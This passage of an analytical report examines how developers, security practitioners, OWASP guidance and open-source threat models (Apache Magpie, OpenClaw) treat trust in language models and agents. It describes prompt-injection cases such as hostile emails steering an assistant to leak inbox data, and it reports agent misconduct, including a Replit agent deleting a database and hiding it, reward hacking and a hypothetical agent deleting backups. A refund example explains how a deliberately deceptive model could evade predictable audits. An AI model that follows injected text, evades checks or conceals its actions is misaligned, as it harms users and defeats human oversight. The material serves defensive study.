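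Eykholt and colleagues conclude that AI developers often delegate security either to the model, "via ambiguous prompts", or to end users who can't fully assess the risks. Their two cases support the claim about users well. The claim about prompts rests more on their general experience, since none of the defences that the first team listed was a prompt. But it is consistent with *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of system prompts, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's message. The study calls them the main control mechanism available to product teams. That seems too strong, because product teams also choose the model's tools and permissions, but a team that believed it would naturally write its security rules in the system prompt.

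More careful design doesn't necessarily take the burden off users. Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its developers recognised the danger of giving an agent control of a computer and added many layers of permissions, but the rules have become hard to understand, so a user may weaken a protection without noticing.

### Leaving it to the supplier

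Security staff at larger organisations have discussed the same problem at a series of closed meetings. The Secure Software Supply Chain Center (S3C2), a group of university researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, invites practitioners to talk about the parts of their software that come from elsewhere. Participants choose the topics by vote, and the published reports don't reveal who said what. Three of the meetings took place in 2025:

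- on 6 March, with 18 practitioners from 17 companies, as Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues (2025) report in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03*;
- on 9 July, with 12 participants from six US government agencies, described by Hamer, Morrison and colleagues (2026) in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07*;
- on 15 September, with 10 practitioners from eight companies, described by Rahman, Acar and colleagues (2026) in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09*.

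One discussion prompt at both industry meetings was "Do you have a process for choosing safe/secure third-party AI models?" In March, some participants said that they paid for the more popular models and left vulnerabilities and licensing to the companies behind them. They regarded popular models as less prone to vulnerabilities than new ones from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. In September, participants still found it hard to choose a model they could trust. Rahman and colleagues write that teams often relied on company agreements and internal checks, and that legal approval and the location of the data also mattered. A team can learn a good deal about the supplier from agreements, approvals and data locations, but very little about how the model will behave.

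The government participants wanted more regulation and clearer policy, and said that contracts currently cover all the risk if something goes wrong. Contracts can establish who pays after a leak, but they don't make a leak less likely. The participants also worried that someone could poison a public model, even one with millions of downloads, and wanted a list of the data that went into each model. Some wanted to keep language models far away from weapons systems. Others pointed out that a system built on a language model is still software, and that anyone who analyses it only as AI will miss most of its problems.

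One participant in March objected to leaving security to the supplier, saying "You can't get in without a badge, but the LLM gets access to everything" and "prompt injection is *your* problem". The participant advised companies to re-examine every interface that already had a trust boundary when they installed a model. Lin and colleagues don't record how many others agreed.

The objection is less obviously right about tampering and misalignment, where a developer who rents a model has to rely on its maker anyway. But it is right about prompt injection, because no supplier can know that a particular shop has connected its mailbox to its refund system. By September, some companies were acting on this point by blocking or tightly limiting unapproved connections made through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to outside tools and data.

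These practitioners were capable of suspecting malice. In March they also discussed malicious commits, which are deliberately harmful changes submitted to a shared codebase. In the best-known example, an attacker spent years making helpful contributions to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, became a trusted maintainer, and then inserted a backdoor. One participant's policy was to assume that any commit could be malicious, and others agreed. They added that intent is hard to establish, because a reviewer can only infer it from what a change does, and an honest bug may do the same thing.

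A misaligned model that behaved well until it had enough access would pose the same problem as the XZ attacker. Yet in the accounts of the three meetings, nobody extends the policy to models. Companies did want people to review code written by AI, but Lin and colleagues say this was because the code might contain accidental vulnerabilities. The participants were mostly specialists in software supply chains, so their views may differ from those of the people who write prompts and connect tools.

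### What developers report without being asked

Public discussions don't depend on an interviewer's choice of questions, as interviews do, though they have other limitations. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects, starting from models active in January 2025. They trained a classifier that identified 312,868 posts about security, and analysed 753 of these by hand. The posts come from people who train models and maintain AI libraries as well as from application developers.

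| Where the problem lay | Times it came up | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own software and servers | 945 | 62% |
| Outside packages, services and tools | 339 | 22% |
| The model's inputs and outputs | 164 | 11% |
| Data | 77 | 5% |

The most common complaint was about incompatible files, frameworks and packages, which caused crashes. Nguyen and colleagues define security broadly enough to include accidents that make a system unavailable, which increases the share of ordinary software problems. Still, about five in six of the problems would be familiar to a developer who had never used a language model.

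The complaints about models covered prompt injection, insecure or malicious code in the output, content filters that blocked too much or too little, and models that never stopped generating text. Developers had few solutions to these problems, and Nguyen and colleagues counted only 33 mentions of the main ones, such as safer prompts and output filters.

Developers also worried about tampering, mostly with files. They warned each other that pickle, a common Python format for sharing models, can run hidden code on the user's computer as soon as someone opens the file. Such an attack doesn't require any change to how the model answers questions. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the problems into eleven groups, none of which is about a model with aims of its own. This is weak evidence about what developers think today, because the posts date from January 2025 or earlier and people usually report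 what has gone wrong rather than what they fear might.

### People who use models in their own work

People now use coding agents on systems where mistakes can have serious consequences. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, 124 recruited through online communities and 79 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Of these users, 52% worked on projects with confidential code, 38% on live production systems and 32% on safety-critical systems.

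Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers, recruited through professional networks and referrals, between November 2025 and January 2026. Most rated their trust in AI tools between 4 and 7 out of 10. Several thought of the assistant as a junior colleague. One described it as "my colleague who is slightly a junior engineer" and said he trusted it, but not completely.

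Then 14 of them did a programming task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro while the researchers watched. None of them mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just been interviewed about it. Only two noticed security flaws that the task description hadn't pointed out. In one case, the assistant had written a profile page that took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The engineers' stated distrust was therefore a poor guide to how carefully they checked. The setting may partly explain this, since one participant said he would not have been satisfied with the result in his actual job.

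Comparing a model to a junior engineer makes sense for a model that makes mistakes. A junior engineer needs supervision and clear instructions, and improves with experience. But most managers don't suspect junior staff of sabotage, so the comparison encourages developers to review the model's work but not to doubt its motives.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked more directly about what an agent may do. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others through industry contacts, Reddit and social media. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved. Almost half of the interviewees, who had time to explain, said they understood this only partly or not at all.

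The 107 people who answered the questions about permissions set fairly clear limits. Nearly all (98%) were more comfortable with read-only access, 62% would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. These limits would help against any of the four causes of harm. More than half (57%) were more willing to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor. But fewer than half said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. This fits a figure Salerno and colleagues cite for Claude Code, whose users approve 93% of requests.

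Security operations staff watch a company's network for attacks, so they might be expected to be the most suspicious of language models. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They recruited participants through industry contacts, LinkedIn and referrals, and required each to have used language models. Most only use models in their work, but a few have built tools on them, such as a system that trains new analysts.

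They worried most about over-reliance. An analyst who gets used to accepting the model's verdict may eventually accept a wrong one and miss an attack. About half blamed the model's errors on missing context, and some of them blamed their own organisations for not supplying the right data. One manager's model kept reporting the nightly backups as possible data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft and the model didn't have the backup schedule. The usual remedies were more context and a person to check the output.

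Thurner and colleagues deliberately left prompt injection and data poisoning out of the interviews, but participants kept raising these attacks anyway. All but one also distrusted the companies that provide the models, mainly because of what might happen to confidential data. When they discussed the model itself, they talked about errors.

### Doubting a model's accuracy and suspecting its intent

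Developers may distrust a model because they expect it to make some mistakes, or because they think it might be pursuing a different goal and hiding it. Either concern may lead them to check the model's work, but a check that catches mistakes can miss deliberate deception.

Suppose the shop's assistant issues 1,000 refunds in a week and 20 of them are wrong. Staff check the 200 largest. If the wrong refunds are errors that occur equally often at every size, staff should find about four, and the manager can multiply by five to get the correct total of 20. If the assistant is diverting money on purpose and knows that staff check only the 200 largest refunds, it can keep all 20 out of that group. Staff then find nothing, and the manager wrongly estimates that there were no wrong refunds.

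Checking 200 refunds at random would find about four in either case, and would miss all 20 only about 1% of the time. So a developer who suspects intent has to check in a way the model can't predict, but doesn't necessarily have to check more. If tests resemble real use, a 2% error rate in them is a reasonable forecast for a model that makes honest mistakes, but a much less reliable one for a model that can recognise a test and behave better during it.

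One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that if models were so good that "errors never occur, over-reliance plays no role". This is true if error is the only danger. But a misaligned model that never made errors would be more dangerous than one that did, because people would have stopped checking it and it would be better at whatever it was trying to do.

The published questions mostly concern accuracy, or are too general to separate the two.

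| Study | What participants responded to | What an answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Whether they have a process for choosing "safe/secure" models | What "safe" means, and whether it covers the model's aims |
| Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues | Whether a method "helped identify important security threats" | Whether they see the model as a possible source of those threats |
| Thurner and colleagues | Five risks: hallucination, bias, drift, over-reliance and data leakage | Whether they would also worry about deliberate harm |
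| Salerno and colleagues | Whether they doubt that agents do what they claim | Whether a false claim would be an error or a lie |
| *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) | "For many tasks, I trust my AI tools more than I trust myself" | Whether "trust" means skill, good faith or both |

Thurner and colleagues showed participants a definition of drift that uses the word "misaligned" to describe a model that no longer suits current security conditions, so the word there means out of date. Participants could add their own risks at the end. The additional risk that Thurner and colleagues report is attacks by outsiders, which suggests that a model's own aims were not a prominent concern for this group.

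In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63% of respondents said they doubted whether agents were taking the actions they claimed. Of the doubts developers report, this comes closest to suspicion, because it concerns the agent's honesty about its own conduct and not only the quality of its code. But agents also report false results by mistake, and the survey doesn't show whether respondents had dishonesty or error in mind. A question about unexpected agent behaviour in an earlier draft might have helped, but the researchers dropped it after a trial run because the multiple-choice answers seemed too restrictive.

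There is some evidence that developers consider more than a tool's competence. Bappy and colleagues cite a study by Wang and others, who found that developers base their trust in code-generation tools on perceived ability, integrity and benevolence. In research on trust, benevolence usually means wanting the other party to do well. A developer who rates a tool as benevolent may be thinking of the model or, just as easily, of the company that sells it. One engineer whom Bappy and colleagues interviewed said that "security vulnerabilities come from people, not from the tools".

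Application developers' answers would matter most here, and researchers already know how to reach them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) used a questionnaire written for people who build agents. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) surveyed 80 people who had built agents for software engineering. It recruited 55 of them through Prolific and required those 55 to describe an agent they had built, so that it could exclude anyone without real experience. Respondents rated statements about their work from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A researcher could use the same scale to compare how much developers agree with "The model might deliberately hide something from me" and with a second statement about the model hiding something by mistake.

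## What does OWASP guidance say about trusting the model?

A team that has never written down its assumptions about the model can borrow OWASP's. OWASP is a non-profit best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks to web applications. It has published a similar Top 10 for software built on language models since 2023, and another for agents since December 2025. The lists have no legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for agents, notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline. A small developer may therefore first encounter it in a questionnaire from a large customer.

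Hundreds of people contribute to the lists, and many work in the security industry. They know a great deal about attacks, but some also have defences to sell. Steve Wilson, who founded the language-model list, is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam. When OWASP (2026) announced the latest edition, it also welcomed four new sponsors, including the security companies F5 and WitnessAI.

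### What the editions tell developers to assume

OWASP has advised developers to distrust the model since the list began. In an early draft, OWASP (2023) told them to "Treat the LLM as an untrusted user" and to set trust boundaries between the model, outside sources and any tools. OWASP's *LLM02*, the 2023 entry on handling the model's output, similarly advises developers to "Treat the model as any other user", and *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* repeats that sentence word for word. Web developers are already suspicious of visitors, and this advice applies the same suspicion to the model, so any software that receives the model's reply should check it first. Checking works whatever the reason for a bad reply.

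OWASP has become less hopeful about a fix for prompt injection. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that prompt injection at first seemed as avoidable as SQL injection, but that turned out to be false. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's edition of 3 August 2026 advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the aim of a system where "when the model is fooled – and it will be – nothing important breaks".

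OWASP advises developers to assume that strangers can discover the system prompt, the tool descriptions and anything else the application shows only to the model, so none of these should contain passwords or other secrets.

The table follows the ten risks through the three editions. Some had different names in earlier years, and the last column is approximate.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | 2023 | What usually sets it off |
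|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | An outsider's text |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 6 | An attack or an accident |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | 8 | Any bad output from a model with too much access |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | 5 | Someone who altered a model or component before delivery |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | 3 | Someone who altered the data |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | 4 | Expensive requests, or an agent stuck in a loop |
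| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | 9 | The model's own errors |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | – | An outsider looking for hidden instructions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | – | An outsider exploiting the search system that feeds the model |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | 2 | Any bad output that other software fails to check |

In 2023 OWASP called misinformation "Overreliance". The newer name shifts the focus from the user who believes a wrong answer to the answer itself.

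In OWASP's September announcement, Wilson summed up the assumption as "AI will sometimes fail or be fooled". These two cases correspond to a mistaken model and a model steered by an outsider. The entries on supply chain and poisoning cover tampered models. None of the ten entries is specifically about a misaligned model, though the one on excessive agency covers it indirectly.

### How votes and incidents produced the 2026 ranking

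Practitioners' votes alone determined the order of entries in earlier editions. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to sort the incidents by risk, and 6,639 of them (86%) contained enough detail to sort. OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The project leaders told ReversingLabs that they didn't want a single noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners. The incidents still had enough weight to move an entry when the two sources disagreed sharply.

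The effect of those weights depends on what OWASP applied them to. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents, so its incident rank was 11 at best. If OWASP had averaged the ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

and any risk that came third in both would have beaten it with a score of 3. Scores that reflect the size of a lead behave differently. Suppose prompt injection gets 100 points from voters and 10 from the incidents, while information disclosure gets 70 and 90. The weighted totals are 77.5 and 75, so prompt injection stays first. Vote and record broadly agreed on the risks that finished second and third, so OWASP probably weighted something like scores, and prompt injection probably won the vote by a wide margin.

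### Does good defence explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and takes the low count to mean that "the defenses are working".

The number of attacks in a public database is roughly A × s × r, where A is the number of attempts, s is the share that succeed, and r is the share of successes that somebody records publicly. A million attempts with s = 0.1% and r = 1% produce 10 records, as do a thousand attempts with s = 10% and r = 10%. The defence effect is the claim that s is small, but a low count could also result from a small A or a small r.

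The newest models resist most injected instructions in their makers' tests, which is some separate evidence that s has fallen. But this is mostly the work of the companies that train the models, whereas OWASP credits teams. The evidence on teams is less favorable. John Sotiropoulos, a board director of the same OWASP project, put the share of current generative AI projects that anyone is securing at 24% in a January 2026 slide deck, *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026). Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which would mean that s should be rising.

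Reporting bias, which makes r small, is a strong rival explanation. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in named products, so that the people who installed them know to update. If a stranger uses an email to get one shop's assistant to issue a refund, there is no product to update, and the shop has little reason to publish the incident. The shop may not notice it either, because the refund looks ordinary in its log.

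The way incidents are classified could also affect the counts. Prompt injection is an attack method, so a classifier that gives each incident a single label may file it by its result instead. An injection that leaks customer data may be filed under information disclosure, and one that deletes a file under excessive agency. Both of those risks ranked high in the incident record.

Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the record shows what has caused harm. That difference may explain some of the gap, because a voter can reasonably rank a rare disaster above a common nuisance, but a count gives every incident equal weight.

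Reporting and sorting seem at least as likely as good defence to explain most of the difference. A fair test would use applications' own logs to compare well-defended applications with poorly defended ones that face similar attacks. Until someone runs that test, the claim that good defence lowered the count is hard to disprove. OWASP kept prompt injection first despite the low count, and would presumably have treated a high count as a reason to keep it there too. The low count doesn't show that any particular team's defences work.

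### The risk that voters underrated

Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents, the widest gap of all. It finished seventh. OWASP defines it as wrong, incomplete or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a critical vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw.

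Reporting bias probably overrepresents wrong answers in a database of AI harms, because people notice them and journalists write about them. But the voters are biased too, since security practitioners think about attackers for a living. Invicti considers the rise of two places "probably still conservative", which seems right for agents, because an agent can act on its own wrong answer before anyone reads it.

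OWASP's definition is broad enough to include a deliberate lie by the model, but its explanations don't cover lying. The causes that Infosecurity Magazine lists from the entry are hallucination, ambiguous prompts and biased data. One remedy is to base answers on authoritative, current sources, which helps when a model lacks good information but wouldn't stop it from deliberately hiding something.

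### Excessive agency, whatever the cause

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a weakness that lets a model's bad output do damage "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". It lists hallucination, a poorly performing model, and prompt injection as triggers, including injection through a compromised tool or another agent. It doesn't list misalignment, but "regardless" covers it, even though "malfunction" is an odd word for deliberate behavior. The 2026 edition keeps the same idea.

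OWASP's example shows all three kinds of excess, in tools, permissions and autonomy. A personal assistant summarises someone's email using an extension that can also send messages. A malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have chosen an extension that only reads mail, given the extension read-only access to the mail service, or required the user to press "send" on every draft.

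The first two remedies would hold against any model. The third depends on the user noticing that something is wrong with a draft, and a misaligned model might write one that looks fine. OWASP also advises that the systems receiving a request, rather than the model, should decide whether to allow it. It groups logging and rate limits separately, as measures that limit damage but don't prevent it. The shop's daily cap on refunds would belong in that group.

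The entry on excessive agency rose from sixth to third in 2026. Jeremy London of the security company Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list was new, but that agents with memory, tools and file access are now normal. The incidents supported the voters' ranking, and Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the agent-security company Zenity, said in OWASP's announcement that the two agreed most clearly on excessive agency.

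Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs plenty of agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that "The cure for excessive agency is more agency — pointed at the right thing." He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt than add more gates and approvals. His approach could work well where a failure does little harm and can be reversed, such as a bad search ranking. It is much less convincing for refunds or deleted records, where the harm comes before the feedback. It also assumes that someone can point the agent at the right thing, and that assumption fails if the model is steered or misaligned.

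The 2026 edition also distinguishes between a model that is a component of an application and one that is an actor. The language-model list covers components, and the agent list covers actors, which are models with tools, memory that lasts between sessions and downstream consequences. The term "actor" refers to what the model can do and doesn't imply that it has aims of its own. The distinction is blurry, because excessive agency stays on the language-model list although it is mostly about tools, and OWASP advises developers to read both lists.

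### The Top 10 for agents

The guiding principle of OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications is "least agency", which the security company Aikido explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. It extends least privilege, the older rule about limiting access, to how much an agent may decide by itself. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to the list, according to OWASP's December 2025 announcement. The review board included people from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

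| Entry | What goes wrong | Who or what starts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden text gives the agent a new goal | An outsider |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | An outsider, or an ambiguous request |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits access it shouldn't have | Loose credentials that someone exploits |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other agent brings in harmful behaviour | Whoever altered or faked it |
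| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Usually an outsider |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information stays in the agent's memory | An outsider |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents act on fake or altered messages | An outsider |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through many agents | An attack or a mistake |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds sure | An outsider, through the agent |
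| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended purpose | An attack, or the agent itself |

Most of these entries describe models that an attacker has steered. The ninth is about trusting the model, but its danger also comes from an attacker, who feeds the agent misleading information that it then repeats confidently.

### Does "Rogue Agents" include a misaligned model?

OWASP's entry on rogue agents covers misaligned agents, along with much else, and its definition varies between accounts. One of Sotiropoulos's slides describes rogue agents as "compromised or malicious", and another describes an agent that "becomes misaligned or compromised" and turns into an insider threat. Unlike a compromised agent, a misaligned one can be a threat without an outsider's involvement.

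PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security company's summary of the OWASP entry, includes agents that appear compliant while pursuing hidden objectives, and reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was for. In one scenario, an agent that nobody has attacked or altered has the job of minimising costs, and it deletes the company's backups because that saves the most money. Zealynx, another security firm, likewise reads the entry as describing the threat that remains when no attacker is steering the agent.

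But the entry doesn't require developers to work out which kind of rogue agent they have. PointGuard AI explains that the entry covers how an agent behaves after it has gone off course, not the intrusion that may have caused this. Hijacked and misaligned agents therefore share a heading. The main worked example in Snyk's *Rogue agents* is a steered model, an indexing agent that misreads its job after processing a planted memo. Snyk's example without an attacker is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software had no aims at all. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when a faulty update left old code running.

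The example OWASP chose is also ambiguous. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario wrote in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, that some agents had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". They cited an agent on the coding platform Replit that deleted a production database. According to Sotiropoulos's slides, the agent had hallucinated a maintenance task, which makes the deletion look like a mistake, but the slides also quote Replit's chief executive as saying that the agent "hid it and lied about it".

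The next slide, titled "'Deceptive' Behaviours not a Terminator Movie", attributes such behaviour to optimisation. It summarises an OpenAI paper as finding that an emphasis on supplying answers makes hallucination worse. This is a sensible warning against inferring malice from logs, but it doesn't rule out misalignment, since a model rewarded in training for looking successful might hide its failures without any malice.

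A bigger gap is that the descriptions mostly concern an agent that *becomes* rogue. They refer to drift, and Snyk recommends watching for departures from the agent's normal behaviour and from a written statement of what it should do. Suppose the shop's assistant has been a little too generous with refunds since its first day, because training taught it to seek high ratings from customers. Its behaviour never drifts, so a monitor trained on its first month would count the generosity as normal. The written statement would help only if it specified how generous the assistant should be, and Snyk acknowledges that few teams have written such a statement.

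### What the Agent Control Standard enforces

OWASP advises developers to put limits outside the model but leaves each developer to build them. The Agent Control Standard is an attempt to make this easier. Zenity originally developed it, according to Forkast, and launched it in May 2026. It moved to OWASP in September. The standard is free to use under an open-source licence, and its launch announcement stated that no single company controls it. But the same few people helped describe the problem and write this remedy. Bargury, who praised the rise of excessive agency, co-created the standard and also sat on the review board for the agent list.

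OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms expose "hooks", points where other software can step in, and how a company's policies apply there. According to NHIMG, the hooks sit at events such as the start of a session, a tool call, a read from or write to memory, and the creation of a sub-agent. In the shop's case, the platform would pause when the assistant tried to issue a refund and check the request against the shop's policy, which might be the $50 ceiling. The standard provides a common place to attach that rule, so the shop could move to another platform without rewriting it. The standard doesn't supply the $50 figure or any other refund rule.

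A rule at a hook, like the shop's other limits outside the model, works regardless of why the model attempts the refund, provided the refund has to go through the hook.

The Agent Control Standard also covers tracing, which relies more on the model. It is meant to let companies trace any action back to "the reasoning behind it". The platform records which tool the agent called and when, but the reasoning comes from the model and may be false, so investigators should give it less weight than the platform's record.

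It is unclear how much the standard can block today. The roadmap in a public copy of the project's code begins with definitions and schemas, then adds hooks and a sample "guardian agent" to oversee the agent doing the task. A working agent that supports denying and modifying actions comes only in version 3. A shop that wants to cap refunds now would still be wise to set the limit in the refund tool itself.

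## What do published threat models say about the model?

Some open-source projects publish their threat models, so anyone can read what their developers assume about a model without interviewing them. Maintainers can also use the threat model to decide whether a flaw reported by an outside researcher counts as a security problem, and a flaw that doesn't count may never get fixed.

### Apache Magpie's semi-trusted executor

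The threat model of Apache Magpie (2026) is unusually detailed. Magpie is a set of agent instructions and tools for people who maintain open-source software. A maintainer runs it on their own computer, inside a coding agent such as Claude Code, to sort incoming security reports, review proposed code changes and prepare releases. Some of this work is sensitive because the agent reads private reports about unfixed flaws in the project, and many of the people who write to it are strangers.

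The project's maintainers reviewed the threat model in November 2026. They promise 36 security properties, disclaim 17 others, and assign a level of trust to everyone and everything involved. They trust the person running the agent and distrust people who write emails, bug reports and comments. They place the model in between, as a "semi-trusted executor" that follows instructions but "can be steered by external content and can err".

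The project trusts the model more for some jobs than for others. The model may read private material if the project has approved its provider, but the programs that check its actions treat every command it writes and every file it could have changed as untrusted input. One of these programs, agent-guard, checks shell commands before they run. According to the project, "an injected instruction and an honest mistake are treated identically".

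Apache Magpie also lists eight adversaries, one of which is a "steered agent", the model itself after it has read outside text and started following instructions in it. It can write any command, change any file that its sandbox lets it write to, and try to widen its own permissions. It can act outside the sandbox only through the checking programs or with the operator's approval. It is therefore much like the fully compromised model that Aljumaily and colleagues simulated. The maintainers exclude some other attackers, including a malicious model provider.

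These choices determine what happens to a bug report. The maintainers run each report through nine tests in a fixed order, and the first match decides the outcome. The table applies their rules to six invented reports.

| What the reporter found | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email made the agent propose publishing private details, and the operator refused | Closed as by design | Magpie doesn't promise that the model will follow its instructions |
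| Hidden text made the agent post a public comment without asking | Valid, high severity | Such actions must wait for the operator's approval |
| The agent misread an honest email and posted a public comment without asking | Valid, high severity | The promise covers the action, whatever caused it |
| The agent posted without asking because the operator had switched off approval prompts | Closed as an unsupported configuration | The promise assumes that the prompts are on |
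| An oddly spelled command got past agent-guard | Valid, medium severity | agent-guard is supposed to inspect the command |
| The model's provider had trained it to sabotage code | Closed, attacker out of scope | The threat model excludes malicious providers |

The fifth report resembles six real reports in the project's history. The second and third reports get the same result, so neither the reporter nor the maintainers need to find out whether the agent was steered or made a mistake.

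The cause does matter for the sixth report, because the test for excluded attackers comes before the test for broken promises. If the reporter blames the provider, the report is closed even if the model got past a guard. The report would be valid if the reporter blamed an email for the same bypass. A sensible maintainer would presumably fix the hole either way. The exclusion is easy to defend, since a malicious provider would also receive any private reports the agent read, and no guard on the maintainer's computer could get them back.

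A misaligned model fits neither description, because no outsider has steered it and its provider may be honest and unaware of the problem. Apache Magpie's threat model has no entry for it, though the guards and approval prompts would still apply, and a report that a misaligned model had got past one of them should count as valid. If the model stayed within the limits but wrote a code change with a subtle flaw, only the human reviewer could stop the change. The maintainers call the reviewer "the final defence against subtle agent error" and assume that the reviewer is competent and acting in good faith. They add that a reviewer who approves everything turns Magpie into the fully automatic system that the project chose not to build. Their assumption is demanding if Magpie's operators behave like Claude Code's users, who approve nearly all requests.

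Two of the 36 promises also depend on the model following instructions. One is that installation stops if someone has moved the version label to different code. For Magpie itself, the agent performs this check by following written instructions, and no program enforces it. The other is that a project's custom settings can't weaken the basic safety rules, which also relies on the model to apply it. The project promises the version check but disclaims any guarantee that the model follows its instructions. The test for disclaimers comes first, so under a strict reading the project would close a report that the agent skipped the check.

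The maintainers know that a disclaimer can cover too much. They checked a draft of the threat model against about 40 past issues and found three passages that would have dismissed bugs the project had fixed. One disclaimed a minor permission feature so broadly that it also covered a bug that let the agent edit its own policy file. The maintainers narrowed all three passages. Any later change to the threat model has to pass the same check, partly because somebody might plant a comment asking the agent to add their rejected finding to the threat model's list of exclusions.

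### OpenClaw's trusted operator

OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant that Eykholt and colleagues examined, also runs on its user's computer. It can run commands, edit files and send messages through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* tells operators to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and only then to consider the model. They should "assume the model can be manipulated" and limit the damage it could do. Each installation serves one trusted operator, or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools, so people who don't trust each other need separate installations. OpenClaw describes most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

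They close a report without action if it shows only prompt injection. To count as a vulnerability, the attack also has to get past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. This is close to Magpie's approach, which assumes an attacker can steer the model and counts a broken limit as a bug.

The two projects differ in which limits are on by default. OpenClaw lets the agent run commands on the operator's computer without asking, and its developers describe this as a deliberate choice about user experience. Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to post a private file on a public website, and the agent follows it without approval. In Magpie, this would break the project's promise if the approval prompts were on. In OpenClaw, under the default settings, it might not cross any boundary, and the developers could close a report of it.

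OpenClaw's own pages are inconsistent on this point. According to the description of its security programme, which may be older, OpenClaw by default denies any command that isn't on an approved list and asks the user. An operator who read only that page would expect to be asked about unlisted commands, but that may never happen.

The same page includes the sentence "Nothing is out of scope", and an early draft of the threat model, OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework*, has a similar one. This doesn't really contradict the exclusion of prompt injection, because a threat model's scope is the dangers it covers, while a bug-reporting policy's scope is the problems the developers agree to treat as flaws. OpenClaw includes prompt injection in its threat model but usually not in its bug-reporting policy.

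A policy like this also affects the public record. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The largest group, 121 advisories, concerned the gateway that connects the system's parts, and only 11 (2.3%) concerned the text that the model reads. The low count doesn't show that steering is a minor problem, because a project that closes injection-only reports will have few advisories about injection however common it is. Similar policies elsewhere may be another reason prompt injection ranked low in OWASP's incident data.

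### Where OpenClaw's attack success rates come from

OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, a later version of the threat model, quotes estimated success rates for prompt injection of 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now older models. It also reports that adaptive attackers, who adjust their attacks to the defence they face, still succeed more than 80% of the time against leading defences.

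The two lower figures come from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to steer 13 models across 41 scenarios. Participants succeeded 8,648 times (3.2% of attempts), and every model failed at least once. Opus 4.5 had the lowest failure rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest.

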